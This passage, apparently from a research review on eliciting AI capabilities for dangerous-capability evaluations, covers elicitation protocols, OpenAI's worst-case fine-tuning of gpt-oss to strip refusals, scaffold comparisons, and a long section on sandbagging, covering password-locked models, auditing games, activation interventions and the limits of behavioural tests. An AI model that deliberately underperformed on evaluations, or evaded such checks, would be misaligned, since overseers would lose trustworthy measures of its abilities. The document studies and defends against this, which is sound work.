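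METR also depends on developers for some of the evidence. It based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own test results, the model's written reasoning, and statements from OpenAI about elicitation and other matters. Such statements may be an outside evaluator's only way to learn what the developer has already tried.

### AISI's protocol

In July 2025, AISI described a protocol that treats each attempt to improve elicitation as an experiment. The researcher first establishes a baseline, chooses the type of analysis and runs a pilot study. Everyone reports results in the same format and includes techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI's announcement links to a separate checklist, "elicitation best practices", which gives detailed instructions for finding and fixing gross failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting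 technique that might help.

METR's guidelines focus on fixing failures. AISI's protocol adds a way to tell whether a change helped. If a team rewrites the prompt, adds a search tool and doubles the token budget all at once, a higher score doesn't show which change mattered. The team can find out by comparing each change separately with a baseline, and the answer may be useful for the next model.

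METR and AISI keep the data for improving a procedure separate from the data for measuring it. In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended a three-way split, with two to five items for informal exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It also asked evaluators to record which settings they discarded and why.

The percentages are only a starting point, and they can leave too few tasks for a precise result. With 100 tasks, 25 might remain for the final measurement. If the model solves about half of them on one attempt each, the standard error is 10 percentage points. The Network notes that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with a large test can reserve a larger share for the final score.

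The search also produces more text than people can easily read. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts for refusals, faulty tool use and distinctive patterns of failure. At that scale, METR's requirement to explain every failed run could take months to meet by hand, so evaluators increasingly need software to find the failures worth repairing.

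### Which methods can an attacker use?

Prompting requires the fewest resources. It takes some patience and an account with the model's provider, and anyone who reads about a good prompt can reuse it. Tools and scaffolds take programming work, and they often increase the number of tokens used in each attempt. Building a good scaffold may take weeks, but once somebody publishes it, others can use it with almost no extra work. Fine-tuning has the highest initial cost because it requires training data, expertise and powerful hardware, but afterwards each attempt costs about the same as before.

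The methods open to an attacker also depend on whether the developer has released the model's weights.

| Method | Main cost | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Hours of trial and error | Any user | Anyone who can run the model or rent access |
| Tools and scaffolds | Programming time, more tokens per attempt | Users with programming skill or a published scaffold | The same people, without a provider watching |
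| Fine-tuning | Data, expertise and hardware | The developer, a thief or insider, and customers if the developer sells fine-tuning | Anyone with the data, skill and hardware |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that malicious users of an open-weight model can undo its safety training, remove code that blocks harmful uses, or fine-tune it for a harmful purpose. Many users lack the skill or motivation to do this, but highly motivated attackers can. A provider of a closed model can monitor users and control what they do with it.

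Even for closed models, a refusal is weak evidence that the model can't do a task. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing a "low-refusal" version with reduced safety restrictions, because people with few resources can often get past refusals through jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) or simple fine-tuning. It also recommends matching the search effort to what relevant adversaries would realistically invest and the techniques they could use.

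Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework makes a similar commitment that the resources spent on elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in its threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 75% on this criterion and noted that Microsoft could say more about the resources it assumes those actors have. Without a figure for those resources, nobody can check whether the evaluator's search was large enough.

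### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it assumed a technically skilled attacker with strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

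The researchers then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and preserved its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test.

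They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead, and it was still worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

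In one biology test, the released model scored zero on a set of free-response questions because it always refused to answer. Counting refusals as successes would have raised the score to 100%, which would have been equally uninformative. After the training, the model answered the questions and scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples from a stronger model and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None of these additions raised the score by more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

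Most of the cybersecurity failures came from general mistakes, such as misunderstanding time limits on tools, wasting time on slow commands, or giving up and guessing. METR's guidelines list several failures of this kind as spurious, so an evaluator following the guidelines might have repaired some or counted them as successes, and reported a higher score. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this sort of work and the problems remained, which suggests they were not so easy to fix.

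#### What the test bounds

If OpenAI's researchers are better at training models than the imagined attacker, their result is a reasonable upper estimate of what that attacker could have achieved on the tested skills with similar methods in mid-2025. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below the "High" level also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

A government or a large company could have done a good deal more. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, with no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. A larger team could have divided the work among several agents, given them specialist software, or combined gpt-oss with other models. It could also have resumed the model's initial training with the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, o4-mini had seen about twice as much biology data and performed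 similarly, which suggests that this last step might not bring a quick gain.

The comparison with other open-weight models is also limited, because the researchers didn't give those models the same malicious training. The published scores therefore understate the worst that an attacker could already do with those models, and gpt-oss may have added less risk than it appears to.

In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines adversarially fine-tuned its Inkling and Inkling-Small models while preparing their open release. It also had the research organisation FAR.AI try to elicit dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that external testers found nothing that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed.

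A standard based on existing models becomes looser each time someone releases a stronger one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add only a little risk but together raise it to a dangerous level, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### How large are the gains?

The five- to twentyfold figure that AISI quoted in 2025 expresses gains from elicitation as equivalent increases in training compute. A technique counts as a fivefold gain if it improves the score as much as training with five times the compute would. This lets evaluators compare very different techniques. However, AISI presented the range as a finding of existing research, so it describes earlier models and methods.

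Developers now build in some of that gain by training models to reason step by step and use tools, both of which evaluators once had to add. Prompting a model to think before answering therefore helps less than it used to. The gain can also vary by task. Further training helped gpt-oss a great deal in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity.

More recent studies report gains in percentage points, and the results vary widely. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found in 2024 that elicitation made a much larger difference on certain agent tasks than switching model versions did. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), cited by Starace, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software benchmark with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. But METR's 2026 scaffold comparison found no significant gain from using the developers' own agents.

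Starace directly compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each attempted 139 questions three times with each scaffold. The first scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions.

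| Model | Gap, errors counted as failures | Gap, runs with a known software defect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | not compared here |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. But among the Claude models, the strongest had the largest gap between scaffolds on these questions, excluding defective runs. More expensive scaffolds weren't always better. Gemini with a plan written in advance was the cheapest combination and also the most accurate on the harder questions.

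The way the scaffolds organised the work probably doesn't explain the whole 28-point gap. The simple loop had a different browsing tool from the other two, and Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning mode, which might have done some of the planning that the more elaborate scaffolds supplied. Chance alone also produces a small gap between the best and worst scores, because that gap can't be negative. The result still shows that an evaluator can't assume a stronger model needs less elicitation.

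### Measuring effort

Since no general figure gives the size of the remaining gain, evaluators could measure how quickly their own search is improving. An effort curve would plot the best development score so far against the hours or money spent. If $d(p_j)$ is the development score of the $j$-th procedure tried, $p_j$, and $e_j$ is the total effort spent by the time the team has tested it, then

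$$b(e) = \max_{j:\,e_j \le e} d(p_j).$$

The curve extends to elicitation the idea behind the capability curve, which varies the tokens in each attempt. Here the token budget stays fixed while the team works on the procedure. METR's 2024 protocol suggested something close to this when it proposed measuring how its capability score grows with elicitation effort. An invented search might look like this:

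| Staff hours so far | Latest work | Best development score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | First prompts | 30% |
| 20 | Better prompts | 34% |
| 40 | More prompts | 35% |
| 80 | New scaffold | 46% |
| 160 | Improvements to the scaffold | 49% |

A sensible stopping rule would require that the performance curve has flattened and that the team has made a serious attempt at every type of method the threat actor could use, including fine-tuning if the model is open-weight. A flat curve isn't enough because the team may only have reached the limit of one method. After 40 hours, the team had reached the limit of its prompts, and the last doubling of effort had gained one point. A new scaffold then gained 11 points.

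Evaluators can also use the curve to extrapolate roughly to a better-resourced attacker. The last doubling of effort in the example gained 3 points. An actor with 1,280 hours could double the effort three more times and, at the same rate, would reach about 58%. This is only a guess, because the next idea might gain nothing or another 11 points, but the curve at least quantifies the effort an evaluator is extrapolating from. METR has separately outlined research that could inform the safety margin. If a new model is only a small improvement on an old one, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that gains in earlier assessments may help estimate what elicitation will add.

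Hours alone will become a poor measure of effort as AI models take over the search. The International Network already lists prompt optimisation by language models as an alternative to manual work. A model that writes and tests prompts overnight uses little staff time but may use a lot of expensive computing, so evaluators should log both staff hours and computing costs. They should also record who did the work, since an expert may need only an hour to find something that a beginner would miss after a week of searching.

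Testing a procedure can cost more than devising it. At AISI's average of $10 per security run, trying one procedure once on 50 development tasks costs $500, and trying 40 procedures costs $20,000. A team could screen procedures with a smaller token budget and test only the best at full length. This risks discarding a scaffold that starts slowly but does well on long runs, so a few of the rejected procedures are worth testing at full length too.

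The best of many noisy development scores is usually a little too high, so the final figure has to come from the separate test set. The curve may also flatten because the team has run out of ideas. METR proposes having another team try to improve the score, which would test for this. The second team could start without seeing the first team's work and spend a fixed number of hours on the development tasks. If it quickly finds a better procedure, the first team stopped too soon.

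## What if the model is holding back?

If the model is deliberately performing badly (sandbagging), a second team will do no better than the first. Larger budgets, repeated attempts and hints help only if the model is trying to solve the task. A sandbagging model can use 50 million tokens making plausible mistakes, fail all hundred attempts and ignore every hint. The capability curve and the team's effort curve would both flatten, as they would for a model that had reached its limit.

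The usual statistics for repeated attempts also don't hold if a model is sandbagging. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts normally put an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of success per attempt. But a sandbagging model has one success rate when it treats the task as a test and another when it doesn't. The failures bound only the first rate, while an attacker may benefit from the second.

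### Sandbagging, refusal and imitation

A model might hide a dangerous ability so that its release isn't restricted. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that people could also cause sandbagging. A malicious developer might train a model to fool evaluators, and a careless one might try to erase a dangerous ability but only hide it.

Refusal is easier to deal with than sandbagging because it is visible. The evaluator can count the refusals or test a version of the model trained to comply. But that training doesn't necessarily affect sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues applied it to two models built to underperform, refusals fell almost to zero, but test scores didn't improve.

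A model can also score below its ability because it imitates people. Redwood Research gives the example of asking a model to fool a detector that reads its internal activity. A model that has learned from human writing may reply as a person would, instead of working out the best way to do the task. Such a model isn't hiding anything, and it would probably underperform in much the same way outside the test.

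If a model avoids harmful tasks in general, including a few of them in its ordinary helpfulness training will probably remove that avoidance. But sandbagging can be far more selective. A model might underperform only on the handful of tests that decide whether the developer releases it, and ordinary training would never include those tests.

Redwood Research argues that a model that sandbags on only a few tasks will have a suspicious gap in its abilities, while one that sandbags on many will have to withstand a large engineering effort to improve it. The gap is harder to notice when nobody knows how well the model should do. The post also doubted that models at the time could sandbag reliably. More recently, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about their situation,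 although they seldom act on such plans.

### The argument for fine-tuning

When the concern is human misuse, evaluators can compare their own skill and labour with the attackers'. That comparison doesn't help if the model itself is the obstacle. Redwood Research sets out a different argument for this case, which is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test and then measure it again. The argument has three premises:

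1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance, so worse work earns a lower reward.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

If all three hold, the score after training should be close to the model's best. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains that training for better performance works against sandbagging because a sandbagging model does worse than it could. This differs from many other risks of misaligned AI, where the usual worry is that a scheming model performs as well as an honest one, which gives training nothing to correct.

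#### Does the behaviour appear in training?

The first premise is weak when there are few dangerous tasks. In Redwood Research's example, a developer has ten such tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of falling in the test half, where the model is never trained on it. If it sandbags on two, the chance that both fall in the test half is 22%. A larger set of similar tasks would reduce this risk, but developers may not have one.

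Evaluators sometimes deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure. This also makes it easier for the model to underperform on only one set. The model may also detect that it didn't write the example answers it is trained on. It could then imitate them faithfully and go back to underperforming when it writes its own. Splicing human and model text together irregularly might prevent this, because the model couldn't predict which comes next.

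#### Can the training signal recognise good work?

The second premise fails if the grader can't tell excellent work from mediocre work, because both then earn the same reward. Example answers don't solve this if the model can do better than the people who write them. The model's best strategy may also be one that no person would use. Redwood Research reports that on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training them to work like the experts might make them worse.

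Capability tests often avoid this problem because they have an answer key. A program can check whether the model recovered the flag. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding an ability on a dangerous-capability test from holding back on safety work, such as searching code for flaws. On safety work, a person or a weaker model usually has to judge the result without knowing the right answer.

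*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether such an overseer is good enough, using models trained to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Combining reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, reliably restored performance. According to a summary from MATS, a research mentoring programme, neither method was reliable alone. Models trained only with reinforcement learning almost always learned to exploit the overseer's mistakes, while those trained only on example answers fell short of their full ability when the overseer was much weaker.

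The combination also depended on the model not being able to tell training from later use. A model that could tell might perform well in training and then go back to sandbagging, in which case the first premise would fail again. The tasks were short and single-step, as The Decoder notes, so the result may not carry over to an agent that works for hours and has many chances to make a subtle mistake.

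#### Does training remove what it penalises?

There is reason to expect that training will stop a model from holding back, because a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing, and "do not sandbag" is a similarly simple rule to learn. But reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. If a model avoids every method that works, and so succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a training run with 8,000 attempts has only about an 8% chance of including a success to reward. Jang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability of some models trained to underperform, whereas supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly recovered it.

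People can help by suggesting strategies and checking that the model follows them. Redwood Research proposes automating this by having one model suggest strategies and another verify the work. A person would step in when performance looks suspiciously poor. The approach works only if somebody can think of a good strategy.

Supervised fine-tuning also has weaknesses. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. If the model sandbags on one training task in a thousand, correcting that task improves its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training puts little pressure on it to change. A model might also be able to learn from experience over a month of use, but training might not bring out this ability at all because the developer can't run episodes that long. More speculatively, a model could interfere with the training process itself, though this would probably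 require very advanced abilities.

### Models built to underperform

Researchers can test the argument on models whose hidden abilities they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. Experimenters measure the hidden abilities using the password, then try to recover them without it.

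A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the full hidden ability. Training on one hidden ability sometimes unlocked others, even those behind a different password. This supports the idea that underperformance is a simple behavior that training can remove. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write them.

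Taylor and colleagues made the test more realistic by running it as a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, underperforming unless given a password. One, Cedar, did so on many kinds of task, and the other, Oak, only on capture-the-flag challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an investigator. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them.

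The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting was especially misleading because honest models also improved with some prompts unrelated to the task. The team was 95% sure that one honest model was sandbagging, but it was a small model padded to look larger.

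The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution by a stronger model, repeated many times. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, and the team identified it as holding back. But the team ran out of time to train Oak on a capture-the-flag solution and decided that Oak was honest, so the team's final result was still only two out of five.

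After the contest, the researchers gave Oak that training, and its score rose by 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other kinds of task had recovered none of its lost performance on capture-the-flag, although training Cedar on a solution to one science question had raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. These results illustrate the first premise. Fine-tuning removed the underperformance when the training tasks resembled the test, but training on different tasks did not work on a model that sandbagged only on a narrow set of tasks.

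Single-example training also raised the scores of some honest models, including one that gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A rise after training therefore doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less for a capability test than it did for the blue team, because an evaluator who needs to know what the model can do can use the higher score without determining why the first one was low.

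Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be easier to elicit full performance from password-locked models than from a model that sandbags for its own reasons, since such a model might adapt to the attempt. Both of their sandbagging models were also made from Llama 3.3 70B, and every test had clear right answers. The experiment is good evidence that evaluators should train the model on the same kind of task as the test, but much weaker evidence that this training is enough.

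### Changing the model's internal activity

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can also intervene while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it underperformed. At each layer, the activity is a long list of numbers, $h$. The average difference between the two conditions gives a direction, $v$, with length 1. The method then replaces the component of $h$ along that direction with its typical honest value, $t^{*}$:

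$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v.$$

Everything else in $h$ stays the same, as do the model's weights. On eleven password-locked models, applying this at a few selected layers recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%. Adding random noise to the weights, which some earlier work had found useful, recovered at most 3%.

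Results were less uniform outside multiple-choice questions. The method recovered at least 92% of the gap in three models specialised for programming but only 39% in a general one. It also failed on models with an additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity each time the model runs. On one such published model, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the model's preferred answer letter. But the text the model wrote was often incoherent, and counting only coherent answers cut the figure to 35%.

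The method needs a reference recording of the model's activity when it answers honestly, which is hard to get in practice. In most of these experiments the researchers had the password, so they could record honest activity. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28% in one comparison. The reference could come from a different subject, and activity recorded on school science questions helped to recover performance on hazardous biology questions. But it had to come from the same kind of sandbagging. A direction taken from models prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing in models trained to underperform. Nobody has established whether the method works on sandbagging that arises naturally.

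In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) targeted attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different parts of the text. They found the heads whose activity became least connected to that of related heads during sandbagging, then trained small adjustments to those heads alone. Instead of using the password, they started the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer, which made the model partly honest. The table shows the accuracy of two password-locked versions of the Mistral model.

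| Method | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

Fine-tuning recovered little here, although it had worked in the earlier studies. One likely reason is that the demonstrations came from a general-knowledge test and the main experiments used only four of them. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the base version. A failed fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to recover, especially if the evaluator tried it once with a few loosely related examples.

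In the last row, putting five examples in the prompt did about as well as the new method or better, even though prompting had failed to expose Cedar. No single technique was best across these studies, so an evaluator who suspects sandbagging should try several.

### What behaviour alone cannot show

Testing a model only by asking it questions and reading its replies has a more basic limit. Mahran (2026) proved in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that if a stronger model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator can tell the two apart by their behaviour.

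Let $P_B(s)$ be what the stronger model, B, perceives when it receives input $s$, and let $P_C(s)$ be what the weaker model, C, perceives. Assume that B can distinguish any two inputs that C can. Knowing what B perceives is then enough to work out what C would perceive, so there is a function $h$ with $P_C(s) = h(P_B(s))$. If C's reply is some function $E_C$ of its perception, B can compute

$$E_C\big(h(P_B(s))\big) = E_C\big(P_C(s)\big),$$

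which is C's reply to every input. The evaluator gets identical evidence from both models, however many questions it asks and however large the token budget. An argument that a model is safe because it failed a behavioural test must therefore assume that the model was cooperating.

The proof assumes that each reply depends only on the current input, which includes any randomness, so the models carry no memory between questions. It also assumes that B knows how C behaves and can compute its replies. The theorem shows that such a strategy exists, but not whether a real model could find it or would use it.

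A model that imitated a weaker one on every input would also be no more dangerous than the weaker one, at least until somebody modified it. A model that imitates the weaker one only on inputs that evaluators are likely to try is more worrying. The theorem covers this case too, because it still holds for a smaller set of inputs. Cedar comes close to being such a model, since it resembled a weaker model throughout the blue team's questioning but did much better when given its password.

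A model imitating a weaker one will probably do so imperfectly, and a perceptive enough evaluator may notice a reply that the weaker model wouldn't have given. But that reply would show only that the two models differ. As Mahran notes, an honest model with unusual weaknesses could give the same replies, so the evaluator needs some independent idea of how honest models fail.

The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from inside the model. Detectors trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity did respond more strongly to Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them in honest models, and the blue team didn't trust them. Nor does the theorem cover fine-tuning or other changes to the weights, because they produce a different model. This is why one demonstration could unlock Cedar after weeks' worth of questioning had failed. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model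 through its provider has to rely on the developer to make such changes.

### Known-answer checks

Since an evaluator can't know whether a real model is hiding something, the best available test of an elicitation procedure is to try it on models that certainly are. A known-answer check works like this:

1. One team measures a model's ability, hides that ability behind a password and confirms that the password restores it.
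2. It mixes the locked model with honest ones, including some that are genuinely weak.
3. A second team, without the password or any knowledge of which models are locked, applies the same procedure it would use in a real evaluation.
4. The first team compares the scores and reports the share of the hidden ability that the procedure recovered.

If $s_{\text{locked}}$ is the score before elicitation, $s_{\text{elicited}}$ the score after it and $s_{\text{unlocked}}$ the score with the password, the share recovered is

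$$R = \frac{s_{\text{elicited}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{unlocked}} - s_{\text{locked}}}.$$

For scores of 20%, 60% and 70%, $R$ is 80%. $R$ can also exceed 100%. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so its $R$ is about 270%. Training must have improved Oak in some way besides removing the lock. To separate the two effects, the team can apply the same training to the unlocked model. If that raises the unlocked score in the first example from 70% to 75%, then 75% is the fairer target, and $R$ falls to 73%.

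We can't use $R$ to correct a real model's score. Suppose a procedure with an $R$ of 80% raises the score by 40 points. If the model was sandbagging in the same way as the practice models, about 10 points remain hidden. But if the procedure doesn't raise the score, the model may not be sandbagging, or it may be sandbagging in a way the procedure doesn't affect.

A check is more convincing if it covers several kinds of underperformance. Le and colleagues succeeded on all eleven password-locked models, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 24% on similar models (at 95% confidence), and a model that learned to sandbag by itself may not be similar. Redwood Research argues that success on a diverse set of practice models would substantially reduce this concern, because the case for fine-tuning doesn't depend much on how the underperformance arose.

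The first team also needs to find out why the procedure worked. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes training that restored the performance of models instructed to sandbag. The training had damaged their ability to follow those instructions, so it would probably not have helped with a model that sandbagged without being told to.

Known-answer checks can also cover only abilities that someone has already observed, because the first team has to measure an ability before hiding it. If a new model has an ability that no one has elicited, testers have no earlier score to compare their result with.

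## When does pushing harder overstate what a model can do?

An evaluator who suspects that a score is too low can keep adding tokens, attempts, hints and training until it rises. The higher score is a better estimate only if the extra successes come from the ability under test and the threat actor could obtain them too. A model that is guessing will eventually guess right if it gets enough attempts, and an agent with more tokens has more time to find a flaw in the scoring program. A hint can give away the answer, training can teach a skill the model lacked, and a search over many prompts tends to pick one that scored well partly by chance.

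### Guessing

A model that knows nothing about a subject and answers four-option questions at random gets 25% of them right on one attempt. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts any correct answer, the model passes

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

of the items. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest passes 98%, so the test barely separates some knowledge from none. Oracle feedback makes the problem worse, because a model that crosses off each rejected option needs at most four submissions.

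The simplest way to prevent lucky guesses is to ask for open answers. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, found that every model it checked on Cybench sometimes tried to guess the flag, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. The range of possible answers still has to be large compared with the number of attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a single guess almost always fails, but a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts because more would make it too likely that flawed reasoning produces a correct answer by chance.

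*Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting a question as solved only if at least a set share of attempts are correct. If the threshold is half of ten attempts, the random guesser passes only 8% of four-option questions. But the same rule would give no credit for an exploit that works once in a hundred tries, which an attacker could still use. The threshold is therefore useful when a model can guess the right answer, but misleading when only real skill produces a success.

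According to METR, a task may reward luck if the model sometimes succeeds on very hard tasks or if its scores vary widely between runs, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. An ambiguous task or a crashing agent could also cause that variation.

### Choosing the luckiest configuration

A search can inflate the result even when no individual score is biased. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good configurations, each with a true success rate of 50%, on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points, so some configurations score above 50% by luck. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the best score too high by

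$$1.54 \times 5 \approx 8 \text{ points}.$$

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of configurations and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. If all 40 procedures in the $20,000 search described earlier were equally good, the best score on its 50 tasks would be about 15 points too high.

The error is usually smaller in practice. Configurations tend to face the same tasks, so an easy batch raises all their scores together. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which would halve it at a correlation of 0.75. Configurations also differ in quality. If errors are again independent but the ten configurations' true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will average about 61%. The configuration that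 achieved it will have a true rate of about 55%, so about 5 of the 11 points gained are real improvement.

The bias can be large when models do the searching. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a small set of items. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. With 16 items, the validation scores of two established prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated the improvement by up to 26 and 7 points respectively.

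Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found a milder effect when they tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored 1 to 3 points above their reference value on average. Part of that gap is a real advantage, because the reference weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally, and the best prompt should beat an average one. When they chose the prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over repeated splits, its score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower. That drop is probably a better estimate of how much luck contributed.

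Leaderboards select winners in the same way, from many combinations of model and scaffold. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The largest error was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, the estimated error was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

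The final figure should therefore come from the separate test set. A fresh run on the development tasks removes the luck in the model's random choices, but the configuration may still suit those tasks unusually well. Testing on new tasks removes both kinds of luck, provided the evaluator doesn't compare several configurations on them and report the best. The result can still be imprecise, however. Hu and Tang found that using 64 unused items eliminated the average error in the measured improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

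Evaluators who can't set tasks aside can estimate the bias statistically. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller sample of $m$ tasks from the $N$ in the test, rank the entries on that sample, and measure how far the winner's sample score exceeds its score on the full test. They multiply the average excess by $\sqrt{m/N}$ to adjust for the full test's lower noise, then subtract the result from the winning score on the full test. In a trial that ranked entries on half of each benchmark and checked them on the other half, this correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

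### Memorised solutions

A separate test set doesn't help if the model has already seen the solutions in training. METR advises developers to filter such documents out of the training data and tries to write tasks that have no published solution. If a model seems to have memorised a task anyway, the specific evidence can take other forms besides long verbatim quotations:

- a solution that appears many times in the training data
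- a high score despite poor reasoning about the problem
- a working program written straight out, on a task that should take several rounds of debugging.

An unusually high score isn't enough to show that a test overstates a model's ability, because a capable model would also score highly. If memorisation has significantly raised the score, METR recommends dropping the task, recalculating the weights of the rest, and writing replacements if several tasks are affected. If evaluators think a success was undeserved, METR allows them to alter and rerun the task only if it has a clear bug or a new trial with people shows that it is significantly easier than it was in the original trial.

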